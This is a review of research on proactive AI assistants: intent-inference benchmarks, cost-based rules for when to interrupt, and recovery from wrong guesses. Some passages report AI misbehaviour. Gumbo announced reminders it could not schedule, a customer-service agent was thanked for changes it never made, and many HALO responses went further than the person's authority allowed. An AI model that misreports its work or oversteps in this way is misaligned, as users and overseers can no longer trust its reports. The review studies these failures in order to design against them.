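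Scores were much lower when models had to write the goal themselves. GPT-4.1 led with 55%, followed by Qwen2.5-VL-72B with 50% and InternVL2.5-78B with 49%. These are average marks, with half a mark for a borderline answer, so they slightly overstate how often the models were right. A small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, scored 72% on multiple choice but only 25% when it had to write the goal. The scores for written goals are the relevant ones for a real assistant, which has no list of four options to choose from.

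Another AI model marked the written answers. When Veerabadran and colleagues tested it on pairs of answers, it agreed with human raters 77% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with each other (75%). It is therefore a reasonable substitute for a human rater, but human raters themselves disagreed about which guess was better a quarter of the time. WAGIBench is also limited as an answer key because its participants knew their goal and acted it out, whereas someone at work might look through several menus before deciding what she wants.

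*Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses unscripted behaviour on phones. Ninety people let a manufacturer log their phone use for two months and wrote short statements of what they intended when they switched apps. The data therefore pairs a record of what people did with their own fresh reports. The resulting test measures how well a model can use a person's earlier intentions to predict the next one and which of about 120 categories it belongs to.

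The best model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that chose the right category 54.2% of the time after training on the task, up from 37.8% before. Without such training, Qwen-Max reached 48.5%, GPT-4o 34.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 15.5%. All of these models are now old. A more lasting result is that naming each past intention before predicting the next one helped. When Yan and colleagues had a trained model skip this step and predict directly from descriptions of taps and swipes, its accuracy fell from 50% to 8.5%.

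*ProAgentBench*, the test that Tang and colleagues built from 500 hours of real computer use, has a similar task. When a person turned to an AI chatbot, the model had to choose which of 16 kinds of help the person wanted. Given only the last few minutes of activity, Qwen3-Max did best, at 38.2%. Tang and colleagues report 39.6% when the prompt also summarized what the person usually asked for in each application. Even that is only slightly better than no inference, since 35.1% of the recorded requests were for looking up information, and always answering "information lookup" would score about 35% if the test has the same mix. Training on the recordings raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 32.3% to 42.1%.

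### Spotting the moment

Neither WAGIBench nor Act2Intention tests whether a model offers help at the right time. Every WAGIBench recording contains a goal that the assistant should act on, so staying silent is never correct, and Veerabadran and colleagues say that testing timing would require a new dataset with more negative examples. ProAgentBench does test timing. It gives the model the last five minutes of activity, has it predict whether the person is about to need help, and checks that prediction against whether the person then used a chatbot.

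These are the results for models given a plain prompt and no special training, with an assistant that always offers help added for comparison:

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.4% | 60.8% | 81.1% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59.3% | 55.5% | 93.4% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 54.7% | 85.7% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.9% | 52.7% | 96.2% | 68.1% |
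| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 53.0% | 51.6% | 97.0% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 51.7% | 50.9% | 94.4% | 66.1% |
| Always offer | 50.0% | 50.0% | 100% | 66.7% |

The last row can be worked out from the others, because their numbers are consistent only if people wanted help at half of the test moments. An assistant that offered help at every test moment would get an F1 score of 67%, so a score close to 70% is only slightly better. Most of these models offered help at nearly every moment.

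Tang and colleagues conclude that determining when to help is easier than determining how, because accuracy was higher for timing than for the type of help. The comparison is unfair, since random guessing would get half of the yes-or-no timing answers right but only about one in 16 of the answers about which of 16 types of help to give.

### What happens when help is rarely wanted

The even split also makes precision look much better than it would be in daily use. Suppose the woman would welcome help at only 5 of the 100 moments when the assistant could speak. The assistant has a recall of 0.8, so it makes an offer at 4 of those 5 moments. Its false-alarm rate, the share of the other 95 moments at which it speaks, is 0.1, which gives 9.5 unwanted offers. Its precision is therefore 4 / (4 + 9.5), or about 30%, meaning about seven in ten of its offers are unwanted.

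In general, if b is the share of moments when the user wants help:

precision = recall × b / (recall × b + false-alarm rate × (1 − b))

The same assistant would look very different depending on b:

| Share of moments when she wants help | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 89% |
| 25% | 73% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 5% | 30% |
| 1% | 7% |

A developer should reduce false alarms first to improve the assistant. If users want help at 5% of moments, perfect recall would raise precision only from 30% to 34%. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 10% to 4%, with recall unchanged, would raise precision to 51%.

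The formula also shows what ProAgentBench scores might mean outside the test. DeepSeek V3.2 had the best precision in the table, at 61%, but it offered help at about 52% of the moments when nobody wanted it. If people wanted help at 5% of moments, its precision would be only 8%. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because Tang and colleagues chose quiet moments that resembled those when people asked for help. Staying silent should be easier while someone is watching a film. Even so, precision measured on an even split is a poor guide to how often real users will want the offers.

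### Real and synthetic data

Recording real people is slow and intrusive, so many researchers use AI models to generate synthetic activity data instead. Tang and colleagues trained the same models on either 741 real examples or 741 synthetic ones, then tested both versions on real recordings.

| | No training | Synthetic data | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, timing accuracy | 57.3% | 62.1% | 74.0% |
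| Qwen3-VL-8B, timing accuracy | 51.7% | 54.8% | 63.5% |

The synthetic data got the rhythm of requests wrong. People tend to ask a chatbot several things in quick succession and then nothing for a long time. Tang and colleagues measured this with a burstiness score, (σ − μ) / (σ + μ), where μ is the average gap between requests and σ is the standard deviation of the gaps. The score is −1 for perfectly regular requests, about 0 for randomly timed ones, and close to 1 for extreme bursts. Real users' requests scored 0.79. When a language model simulated the decision whether to ask for help at the same candidate moments, the resulting requests scored only 0.17. An assistant trained on such data would have little chance to learn that someone who has just asked a question is likely to ask another.

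The real data came from the same group of mostly student volunteers as the test data, so the models could learn habits particular to that group. A product might not have data from its own users, so the 12-point gap for Llama may overstate how much real data from strangers would help.

Synthetic data can still be useful for training if the test uses real behaviour. About 82% of Yan and colleagues' 72,511 intentions were synthetic, but none of those were in the test. People who didn't know the source of each sample also rated its realism from 1 to 5. Real intentions averaged 4.19, those a model generated from real users' profiles averaged 3.91, and those from invented profiles averaged 3.55. These ratings suggest the synthetic requests were plausible, though such requests can still come at unrealistic times.

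### Completing the help

Static recordings can't show what happens after an offer, because the person recorded never received one. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated users instead. In each of 143 tasks, one AI model plays a phone user with an assigned goal, such as scheduling a meeting that someone has proposed by email. The simulated user has to move through the apps screen by screen, as a person would, while the assistant observes each step and can read data from all the apps. The assistant can wait or propose something, and it acts only if the simulated user accepts. The software then checks whether the apps ended up in the right state.

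With GPT-5-mini as the user, seven assistants performed as follows:

| Assistant | Turns with a proposal | Proposals accepted | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.1% | 67.1% | 42.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 12.8% | 78.2% | 42.0% |
| GPT-5 | 28.1% | 70.2% | 37.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.5% | 71.2% | 35.1% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 20.5% | 63.7% | 18.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23.0% | 58.4% | 10.0% |
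| Gemma 3 4B | 14.2% | 17.6% | 3.0% |

Claude completed as many tasks as Gemini 3 Flash but made fewer and better proposals, so it would be less annoying to use. Qwen 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a user's own device, had almost as many proposals accepted as Gemini 3 Flash but completed less than half as many tasks. It could often tell what the user wanted but failed to do it. None of the assistants was dependable. Claude completed 60.8% of tasks at least once in four attempts, but only 18.2% all four times.

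These numbers depend heavily on which model simulates the user. In a smaller test with 50 of the tasks, GPT-5-mini as the simulated user accepted 79.8% of Claude's proposals, and task completion was 45.5%. With the same assistant but Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the user, acceptance fell to 49.5% and task completion to 26.0%.

Claude had the highest acceptance rate with every simulated user, but the ranking by tasks completed depended on which model played the user. Claude completed more tasks than Gemini 3 Flash when GPT-5-mini was the user, but fewer when Qwen 3 4B was (36.5% against 44.5%). These results only partly support Nathani and colleagues' argument that the ranking of assistants stayed the same, which would make simulated users good enough for comparisons. Anyone choosing a model this way should try more than one simulated user. The researchers acknowledge that their simulated users don't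 get tired or vary in how much they trust an assistant.

Act2Intention separates wrong guesses from failed execution. The system succeeded at most 22.7% of the time when it had to work out what the user had been doing, predict what they wanted next and do it. When Yan and colleagues replaced the predicted goal with the correct one, the success rate more than doubled to 47.6%, but over half of the tasks still failed.

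### Scores for newer models

Most of the models above are at least a generation old. The newest large set of scores is in *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, October 2026). Twenty annotators judged 8,000 responses from ten models in 400 invented situations, each built around a need such as a missing document or an approaching risk. The models could search the person's mail, calendar, chats and files before deciding whether to act. The annotators accepted a response only if its timing, content and scope were all suitable, and they accepted silence when it was the right choice.

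Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest share of acceptable responses at 72.9%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 69.8% and Grok 4.7 at 65.3%. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best open model, scored 56.6%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 51.8%. Part of Gemini's lead came from staying silent, which it did 30% of the time. The annotators agreed with about three quarters of those decisions. When Gemini did act, about 72% of its responses were acceptable. Qwen3.8-27B stayed silent in only 3 of 800 cases, and 55% of its responses were acceptable.

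These scores are encouraging, but they aren't directly comparable with the ones on real recordings. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the situations, and every one contains a need, so the test has no cases where the user needs nothing. The annotators also judged on behalf of invented people. The evidence came from apps and files, so the scores don't show whether a model can interpret behavior such as a pause over the Insert menu.

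Other recent tests also show that skill at a task doesn't guarantee good judgement about when to start it. *π-Bench* (2026) reports a clear distinction between completing tasks and being proactive. In *KnowU-Bench* (2026), which tests phone assistants, the ranking of models was less stable on proactive tasks than on explicit ones. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) gives separate scores for task capability and timing, which it calls "temporal allocation". Claude Opus 5 had the highest capability score, 65.1, and scored 51.7% on timing, where every other model was below 20%.

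Of the 3,575 responses that annotators rejected in HALO, 61% came too early or went further than the evidence or the person's authority allowed. Responses that came too early were almost three times as common as ones that came too late.

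## Deciding when to offer help

The assistant estimates a probability of 0.60 that the woman with the quarterly report wants a chart like last quarter's. Whether it should offer one also depends on how much a wrong offer would disrupt her. An unwanted panel would take only a glance if she is idly looking through the menu, but it could make her lose track of the conversation if she is on the phone to her manager.

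### The rule for interrupting

In 1999 Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, turned this trade-off into a calculation. (In a mixed-initiative interface, either the person or the software can take the next step.) Gumbo, the assistant that Shaikh and colleagues built on GUM, uses a version of it with four quantities:

- p, the probability that the user wants the help
- B, the benefit of an offer she wants
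- C_FP, the cost of a false alarm (FP stands for "false positive")
- C_FN, the cost of a missed opportunity (FN stands for "false negative")

The calculation compares expected utilities. The expected utility of a choice is its average value, with each outcome weighted by its probability. An offer gains B if she wants it and loses C_FP if she doesn't. Silence loses C_FN if she wanted help and costs nothing otherwise:

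value of offering = p × B − (1 − p) × C_FP

value of silence = −p × C_FN

Gumbo favours the offer if the first value is higher. Collecting the terms that contain p gives p × (B + C_FP + C_FN) > C_FP, so the assistant should offer help when:

p > C_FP / (B + C_FP + C_FN)

If we assume for now that she wants help whenever the assistant guesses right about the chart, p is 0.60. With B = 4, C_FP = 2 and C_FN = 1, the threshold is 2/7, or 0.29, so the assistant makes the offer. On average, the offer is worth 1.6 and silence is worth −0.6. Then her phone rings. An unwanted panel would be more disruptive during the call, so C_FP rises to 12 and the threshold to 12/17, or 0.71. The assistant now waits, although p is still 0.60.

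Horvitz points out that deep focus on another task raises the threshold, while being rushed lowers it because silence then costs more. If the report is due in ten minutes, C_FN might be 5 instead of 1:

| Situation | B | C_FP | C_FN | Threshold | Decision at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At her desk | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.29 | Offer |
| On a call | 4 | 12 | 1 | 0.71 | Wait |
| At her desk, report due in ten minutes | 4 | 2 | 5 | 0.18 | Offer |
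| On a call, report due in ten minutes | 4 | 12 | 5 | 0.57 | Offer |

Gumbo has a language model rate the benefit and both costs from 1 to 10. A cost of 12 is off that scale, but the maximum of 10 would still put the threshold at 0.67 and keep the assistant quiet during an ordinary call. The scale also caps the threshold at 10/12, or 0.83, so a suggestion with a probability of 0.9 would pass even if the user were in a job interview.

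### Counting the same gain twice

Developers can easily count the same gain in both B and C_FN. Suppose the chart takes her five minutes alone and one minute with help. A developer might enter the four minutes saved as B and again as C_FN, because she loses them if the assistant stays silent. If a false alarm is valued at 2, this lowers the threshold from 0.33 to 0.20, and the assistant interrupts more often than it should. C_FN should include only harm that B leaves out. If the 1 in the running example is already part of the 4, the correct thresholds are 0.33 at her desk and 0.75 on the call, and neither decision changes.

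Gumbo is prone to this error. Its prompt asks the model to rate how helpful assistance would be and, separately, how critical it would be if the user needed it, and those two ratings probably rise and fall together. If all three ratings are equal, the threshold is one third, so Gumbo can offer help even when the estimated chance that the offer is unwanted is almost two in three. Horvitz's original version makes the error easier to avoid because it gives a value to each of the four outcomes (help or silence, wanted or unwanted), and only the differences between these values affect the threshold.

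### When the probabilities are unreliable

Since a right guess about her goal isn't always wanted help, Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, estimate two probabilities, one that the user needs help and one that she would accept an offer. Their assistant speaks when the probability of acceptance reaches:

C_FP / (C_FP + probability of need × C_FN)

There is no separate B here, so C_FN must include everything the user loses when the assistant stays silent. With C_FP at 2 and C_FN at 5, the threshold for the probability of acceptance is 0.40 when the probability of need is 0.6, and 0.80 when it is 0.1. The assistant will therefore usually not offer help that the user might accept but hardly needs. When the probability of acceptance is close to the threshold, the model reasons about the case again more slowly before deciding.

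Fu and colleagues tested this on 233 sequences of user activity from coding, writing and daily life. Three AI models voted on whether help was needed and likely to be accepted, and the results matched human judgments for 89% of a sample of 229 events. About 23% of PRISM's offers were unwanted, compared with 50% for an earlier model trained for the same task. Both detected almost every moment when help was wanted.

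Much of that improvement may come from the training, because the cost-based thresholds did badly when Fu and colleagues tested them on their own:

| Threshold | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | 72% | 92% | 81% |
| Based on costs alone | 60% | 39% | 47% |
| Based on costs and need | 68% | 72% | 70% |

Fu and colleagues attribute this to poorly calibrated estimates of need. A stricter threshold normally lowers recall but improves precision. Here the cost-based threshold lowered both, which suggests that the model's most confident guesses were no better than its others. A desktop assistant could easily have the same problem, since GUM's confidence scores were also badly calibrated in the study that used screenshots. Until a developer has checked the probabilities against users' own answers, a fixed threshold is probably safer.

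### Why offers need a limit

The rule treats each suggestion as if it were the only one. Gumbo generates five candidates for every new proposition, and Shaikh and colleagues found that too many of them still passed the threshold. One panel might distract the woman only for a moment, but a fourth in the same minute could make her switch the assistant off. The benefit of a suggestion also depends on what she has already accepted, since a second offer of the same chart is worth nothing to her.

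Gumbo removes suggestions that repeat the wording of earlier ones and shows at most one per minute. It enforces this limit with a "token bucket", a method from computer networking. The bucket gains a token at a fixed rate, each suggestion uses one, and Gumbo shows nothing when the bucket is empty. The limit prevents bursts but would still allow 480 suggestions in an eight-hour day. It also doesn't reserve tokens for the best suggestions, so a trivial suggestion could delay an urgent one.

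Alternatively, the assistant can raise the penalty for a false alarm with each recent offer. If the penalty is 2 for the first offer, 4 for the second, 6 for the third and 8 for the fourth, the probability thresholds for offering help are 0.29, 0.44, 0.55 and 0.62. At a probability of 0.60, the assistant would make the first three offers and withhold the fourth, but it would still make a fourth offer at 0.90.

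*Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) both limits and penalizes interruptions. An agent working on a user's request may interrupt at most N times per session, counting clarifications, confirmations and suggestions. Each interruption also carries a penalty that depends partly on how useful the answer is likely to be. On a ten-point scale of usefulness, a question rated 9 adds 0.1 to the penalty and one rated 2 adds 0.8. The penalty is then multiplied by how much the user minds being interrupted, and the agent tries to maximize its reward minus the result. An assistant that monitors activity all day could have a similar daily limit, which would give it a reason to save its offers of help for when they matter most.

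Horvitz and colleagues used a simpler safeguard in Lumière. The system stored what it had recommended and did not offer help again until its list of the most likely topics changed. If the woman ignored the chart panel, it would not reappear just because she kept looking at the same menu.

### Between silence and action

An assistant can do nothing, ask whether the user wants help, or start the task itself. LookOut, the system Horvitz describes in the 1999 paper, worked inside Microsoft's Outlook mail program. It read each message the user opened and estimated the probability that she would want to look at her calendar or schedule an appointment. If the probability was low, LookOut did nothing. If it was higher, LookOut asked whether she wanted help, and if it was higher still, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for her to check and save.

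Asking and acting have separate thresholds because they carry different risks. An unwanted question is usually less trouble than an unwanted appointment, but when the user wants the appointment, a question only delays it. LookOut had default values for these outcomes, and users could change those values or set the two thresholds directly.

The threshold for moving from a milder response to a stronger one is:

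extra cost if unwanted / (extra cost if unwanted + extra gain if wanted)

This works for any number of responses. The values below are invented, except that silence and the offer keep their values from the earlier example:

| Response | Value if she wants help | Value if she doesn't | Best when p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | −1 | 0 | Below 0.11 |
| Quiet cue: an icon changes colour | 1 | −0.25 | 0.11 to 0.27 |
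| Question: "Are you making a chart?" | 3 | −1 | 0.27 to 0.50 |
| Offer: "Insert a chart like last quarter's?" | 4 | −2 | 0.50 to 0.67 |
| Prepared draft: a finished chart in a side panel | 5 | −4 | 0.67 to 0.80 |
| Action: the chart appears in her report | 6 | −8 | Above 0.80 |

An offer is still the best response at 0.60, but between 0.29 and 0.50 a question now does better than the offer the simple rule would have produced. Adding milder options makes an assistant less intrusive without making it less helpful.

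The quiet cue is especially useful during the call. Even if the call makes the cue six times as disruptive, its average value is 0, compared with −0.6 for silence and −2.4 for an offer. The assistant can change the icon's colour and let her look when she hangs up. LookOut used a similar cue, a red check mark on its icon. Users could hover over the icon to see a summary of what LookOut would have done.

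### Reversible steps and confirmation

The value of −8 for an unwanted chart assumes that she has to find it, delete it and repair the layout. If she can remove it with one click and the value rises to −6, the threshold for acting falls from 0.80 to 0.67. If the assistant also emailed the report to her manager, the value of a mistake might be −100 and the threshold would be 0.99. This is why Gumbo could research suit rentals without asking but was not supposed to order a suit.

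An undo button helps only if the user notices the mistake. If the assistant silently replaces a chart in a report and the user sends it without looking, undoing the change afterward won't correct the copy already sent. An assistant that acts without asking should make its changes visible. Otherwise, the developer should treat them as irreversible when setting the threshold for acting.

Asking for confirmation turns an action into an offer, which takes the user a moment to answer and removes most of the risk. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of an early version of an assistant called ProAIDE with seven professional programmers. They found it intrusive when the chat panel opened by itself and preferred a small pop-up that let them choose. One said that accepting a large set of changes at once felt too risky. The next version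 of ProAIDE showed a short notice first, then the suggestion, and changed the code only when the programmer clicked to apply it. In the later field study, however, one participant wished the chat would open immediately after a failed edit.

An assistant can also reduce the risk by offering less specific help. *Proactive Reasoning in Mobile HCI* (Salovaara, 2004) arranges a user's tasks in a hierarchy and attaches help to each level. The assistant might assign a probability of 0.9 to the woman preparing the quarterly report, but only 0.6 to her wanting a chart. With a threshold of 0.71, it could offer last quarter's files without offering a chart. The method assumes orderly work, visible actions and one task at a time. The last assumption would fail if a colleague asked her for an old file while she was working on the report.

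### Horvitz's twelve principles

The thresholds are part of a broader set of design principles in Horvitz's paper. In brief, an assistant should:

1. Provide help that is clearly better than doing the job by hand.
2. Take account of its uncertainty about the user's goals.
3. Consider the user's attention when timing its help.
4. Weigh the expected costs and benefits before acting.
5. Ask about important uncertainties, while counting the cost of bothering the user.
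6. Let the user start and stop its help directly.
7. Keep the cost of wrong guesses low.
8. Do less when it is less sure.
9. Let the user refine or finish its work.
10. Behave with the courtesy people expect from a helpful assistant.
11. Remember recent exchanges, so that the user can refer back to them.
12. Keep learning about the user.

Several of these limit the damage when the probability is wrong, as it often will be. If LookOut couldn't find an exact time in a message, it opened the calendar at the right week and let the user do the rest. If she didn't answer its question, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It waited longer for an answer when it estimated a higher probability that she wanted help, or when it detected her saying "hmm".

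In the spreadsheet example, the assistant might do less and just open last quarter's report at the page with the charts. The user could then copy the colours, check an old total or send the file to a colleague, so this would help whichever of the three explanations for her mail search is right.

### Choosing the moment

An offer can pass the threshold and still come at a bad time. Horvitz measured how long people looked at a message before they used LookOut's scheduling help. They took longer with longer messages, up to a point, so LookOut set the delay before its offers by message length. It could also learn an individual user's timing.

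Waiting works in the running example too. By the time the call ends, the woman may have made the chart herself, so the probability that she wants help might have dropped from 0.60 to 0.40. But the penalty for a false alarm has returned to 2, which lowers the threshold to 0.29. Since 0.40 is above that threshold, the assistant should now make the offer it held back.

*Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Lazaro and colleagues, 2025) summarizes earlier research which found that programmers spend significant time rebuilding their train of thought after an interruption, leading to errors and frustration. People find interruptions less disruptive when their mental workload is low or when they are between subtasks. Pu and colleagues applied these findings in Codellaborator, a programming assistant that offered help after events such as when the user ran a program or pasted in several lines, and after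 30 seconds without activity.

Eighteen computer science students used two proactive versions of the assistant and one that only answered requests. The students responded usefully to 53% of 398 unprompted interventions, ignored 35% and found 12% disruptive. They spent about 19 seconds interpreting each response from the proactive versions and 34.5 seconds interpreting each one from the version that only answered requests. But they didn't finish the tasks significantly faster with the proactive versions. On a seven-point scale, they rated disruption at an average of 1.6 for the version that only answered requests, 4.6 for the basic proactive version, and 3.8 for the proactive version with a visible cursor showing what the assistant was doing. The difference between the two proactive versions was not statistically significant, so the cursor may not have reduced disruption.

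Kuo and colleagues followed 15 professional programmers for five days of their normal work. ProAIDE offered suggestions at three points, including just after a "commit", when a programmer saves a finished set of changes to the project's history. Together the two studies give a fairly clear picture of which moments work:

| Study | Moment | Share of offers that people took up |
|---|---|---|
| Pu and colleagues | After pasting or changing several lines | 73% |
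| Pu and colleagues | After writing a comment in the code | 69% |
| Pu and colleagues | After running the program | 67% |
| Kuo and colleagues | After a commit | 52% |
| Kuo and colleagues | After an unclear request to the AI | 46% |
| Kuo and colleagues | After rejecting an edit by the AI | 31% |

The percentages aren't comparable between studies. Kuo and colleagues counted an offer as taken up if a participant simply opened it, and only 27% of their participants rated the suggestions as reliable. Programmers dismissed 62% of the offers that followed a rejected edit, and one programmer compared these offers to advertising. They may have dismissed them as much because they had just said no as because of the timing. Kuo and colleagues also report that engagement stayed stable over the five days, but the number of active machines fell from 18 to 8, and those who kept using ProAIDE were probably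 the people who liked it.

The best moments to offer help mostly came just after someone finished a step. Pu and colleagues also found few disruptions during debugging, which accounted for 26% of interactions but only 7% of disruptions. Writing new code was no more disruptive than average by that measure, with 38% of interactions and 33% of disruptions, although they say that most disruptions occurred while students were doing it.

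Inactivity was a poor signal for offering help, because students who had stopped typing were often thinking hard and wanted to try the problem themselves first. The woman's pause over the Insert menu may likewise mean that an interruption would be unusually disruptive. A developer should therefore let a pause raise C_FP as well as p, and look for better evidence, such as the user opening and closing several menus without choosing anything.

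If the assistant waits until she finishes a step, its offer can come too late. Programmers can still use a review after a commit because the code is still there to improve, but an offer to make a chart is useless once she has made it. The assistant can wait until she saves the report to offer to check it, but it has to offer help with the chart earlier, perhaps when she returns from her mail to the spreadsheet.

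### How often is too often?

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Need Help?*, gave 65 students a programming assistant that made suggestions and compared it with an ordinary chatbot. Two versions of the assistant waited at least 20 seconds between sets of suggestions. The third, called Persistent Suggest, waited 5 seconds and showed five suggestions at a time instead of three.

| Version | Increase in test cases passed | Students who preferred it to the chatbot |
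|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 18% | 90% |
| Suggestions with a preview of the changes | 12% | 80% |
| Persistent Suggest | 12% | 47% |

Many students found Persistent Suggest distracting or annoying, and outside an experiment they could have turned it off. A developer who looked only at productivity would have had little reason to reject it. Students opened more suggestions with it than with the basic version (9.5 per task against 6.4) but copied fewer (2.1 against 3.1), although neither difference was statistically significant.

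The experiment doesn't show that taking the initiative caused the productivity gains. The proactive assistants could see the student's code and the ordinary chatbot couldn't, so some or all of the gains may have come from the extra information. Persistent Suggest also lacked some of the instructions given to the other versions, so the frequency of its suggestions may not be the only reason people disliked it.

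These three programming assistants relied on fixed triggers and timers instead of calculating expected utility. Sometimes a language model was also used to check whether there was anything useful to say. The studies help estimate when a false alarm does little harm, but they don't show whether Gumbo's rule would do better than a well-chosen list of triggers.

### What happened to Lumière's offers

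Microsoft's 1997 Office Assistant, whose English version became known as Clippy, is the best-known descendant of this research. It kept Lumière's probabilistic reasoning about what the user might need, along with information about the current document and view, and presented the results through an animated character. According to Horvitz and colleagues, the Office team dropped the user profile, the detailed patterns of events, and the part that decided when to speak, so the Assistant gave its inferences only on request.

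Chen and colleagues describe the Office Assistant differently, as a program that offered unprompted help based on what it inferred from people's actions in Word. Horvitz and colleagues worked on the technology, so their account of how it made decisions is probably more reliable. Both descriptions could be true if the unprompted tips came from simple fixed rules.

Chen and colleagues call the experience of using Clippy "less than ideal" and add that many early proactive assistants drew negative reactions because they could do less than people expected. Clippy's name is still shorthand for unwanted help, and Shaikh and colleagues put "General Clippy Models" in the heading above their account of Gumbo's failures. But Clippy's reputation is weak evidence against the expected-utility rule, because Clippy didn't use that rule. Lumière's help window let users adjust the threshold with a "volume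 control", and it displayed an apology and disappeared if they ignored it, but Office 97 users never got to try it.

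## Recovering from wrong guesses and learning from them

The woman with the quarterly report closes the panel that offered her a chart like last quarter's. Her closing it shows that something was wrong with the offer, but not what. She may not want a chart, she may already have made one, or she may want one but not while she is reading figures to her manager over the phone. If the assistant records all of these cases as a dislike of chart offers, it will usually be wrong.

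| What went wrong | In the spreadsheet | Sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | She was looking for a file that a colleague wanted | She closes the offer and does something unrelated, or undoes the chart | Withdraw the offer, undo any change, ask if the answer still matters |
| Right goal, wrong time | She wants the chart but is on the phone | She ignores the offer, then makes the chart after the call | Keep the guess, offer again at a better moment |
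| Already done | The chart is on the next sheet | The finished chart is in the file | Check the file just before offering, and drop the offer |
| Failed action | The new chart plots the wrong columns | The file doesn't match what the assistant reported | Undo, check the result, tell her what failed |
| False belief that persists | The assistant thinks she loves pie charts because she once fixed a colleague's | The same mistake returns in different offers | Correct the proposition and revise whatever the assistant inferred from it |

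An undo is a better sign of a wrong goal than a dismissal, because it takes some effort. Lumière counted an undo as evidence of an unwanted effect, and an assistant can do the same after its own actions. But an undo can be ambiguous. If the assistant inserts a chart and the user undoes it, she may have wanted the chart somewhere else on the page. A short question ("Wrong chart, or no chart?") would settle it. Horvitz and colleagues experimented with calculating when an answer would be worth the trouble of asking, but their Excel prototype only watched the user and waited for her to type questions.

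An assistant can easily mistake bad timing for a wrong guess about the user's goal. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* notes that people may react badly to reasonable help if it comes at a bad moment, leaves them too little control or has the wrong tone. The evidence that the goal was right often arrives later. For example, a user might close a panel that offers to make a chart, then make the chart herself ten minutes later. An assistant should therefore wait a while before deciding what a dismissal meant.

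Checking whether the work is already finished takes little effort, and it matters because several seconds can pass between a screenshot and the resulting offer. Failed actions need a similar check against the file or calendar itself, because an assistant's own report can be false, as when Gumbo announced reminders it could not schedule. Nathani and colleagues give their assistant only read-only tools until the user accepts a proposal, so a wrong guess that the user refuses leaves nothing to undo.

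### Lumière's hidden experts

Before building Lumière, Horvitz and colleagues wanted to know how well people could infer what help a user needed. With psychologists at Microsoft's usability laboratory, they gave spreadsheet tasks to people with varying Excel skills. They told these users that an experimental help system would track their activity and occasionally guess how best to help. The advice, which appeared on a second monitor, actually came from experts watching from another room, a method known as a "Wizard of Oz" study.

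The experts didn't know what tasks the users had, so they were in much the same position as a desktop assistant. The researchers filmed the experts and users thinking aloud, so they could compare what the expert believed with what the user was trying to do.

The experts could identify people's goals, but they found it hard. They were typically unsure of the goal and of how much any particular advice would help. Sometimes they recognized the goal with an "Aha!" after a period of confusion.

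Wrong advice often distracted users, who tried the features it described even though they had heard that the system was experimental. The experts took this as confirmation that the advice was right and sent more like it, which led users further from their task.

An assistant that counts accepted offers has the same problem. Suppose it starts out 60% confident that she wants a chart, and that she follows a right suggestion 90% of the time. How much it should learn from her acceptance depends on how often she would follow a wrong one. The numbers here are invented:

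| How often she follows wrong advice | Confidence after one accepted offer | After three |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 73% | 90% |

The experts behaved as if they were in the first row when their users were closer to the second. Even the 90% is too high, because it treats the three acceptances as independent. Once she has opened the chart menu on the assistant's advice, she is more likely to follow its next piece of advice about charts, whatever she originally wanted. Acceptance is therefore weak evidence of a correct guess. Keeping the chart and sending the report with it is better evidence, though she could also do that because deleting the chart is a nuisance.

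With practice, the experts got better at avoiding this. They gave advice more cautiously, broke it into small, simple steps, and began to phrase it conditionally, such as "if you are trying to do x, then...". For the woman with the spreadsheet, that might be "If you want a chart like last quarter's, its colours are saved in the old file." She can see whether the condition applies and ignore the advice if it doesn't. Her acceptance also becomes more informative. If the wording reduces how often she follows wrong advice from 50% to 20%, one acceptance raises the assistant's confidence to 87% instead of 73%.

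Horvitz and colleagues give no counts for any of this, so we can't tell how often the experts fooled themselves or how much the new wording helped. But conditional wording has almost no downside, and a language model can easily produce it.

### Users who say thank you for a failure

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) found a similar trap in what users say. The study used small language models as shopping agents in a simulated store. Each night, the software trained the agents further on whichever of the day's attempts a judge had accepted. In one version, the judge was a separate model that saw the shopper's request and reaction but not the purchase.

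When the simulated shoppers behaved more like people, the judge sometimes mistook failures for successes. One shopper asked for men's loafers, got nothing, and warmly thanked the agent for trying before leaving. The judge gave this exchange its top score with 92% confidence, so the agent trained on it that night. Three of the five agents that learned this way fell from about 13 points out of 100 to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered. Each had trained on only one to three such failures.

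Kongsilp then built a judge that first checks whether the reaction contains a clear verdict on the result. If it doesn't, the agent learns nothing from it. The share of give-ups and polite complaints mistaken for success fell from 15.8% to 1.0%. With this judge, four of five agents scored 53 to 60 after two weeks, compared with 63 for agents that learned from the true outcome. But clear verdicts were rare, and by day 60 these four agents had dropped to between 9 and 22, although very few of their lessons were failures. The cause of the decline is still unknown.

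An assistant can correctly see that a user is satisfied and still be wrong about whether it did the task. In a customer service test, customers couldn't see the database that the agent was supposed to update, and many sincerely thanked it for changes it hadn't made. The judge correctly read them as satisfied, yet 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. The woman can see whether a chart is right, so her "perfect" is evidence that it is, but if she thanks the assistant for setting a reminder, she is only trusting what it told her.

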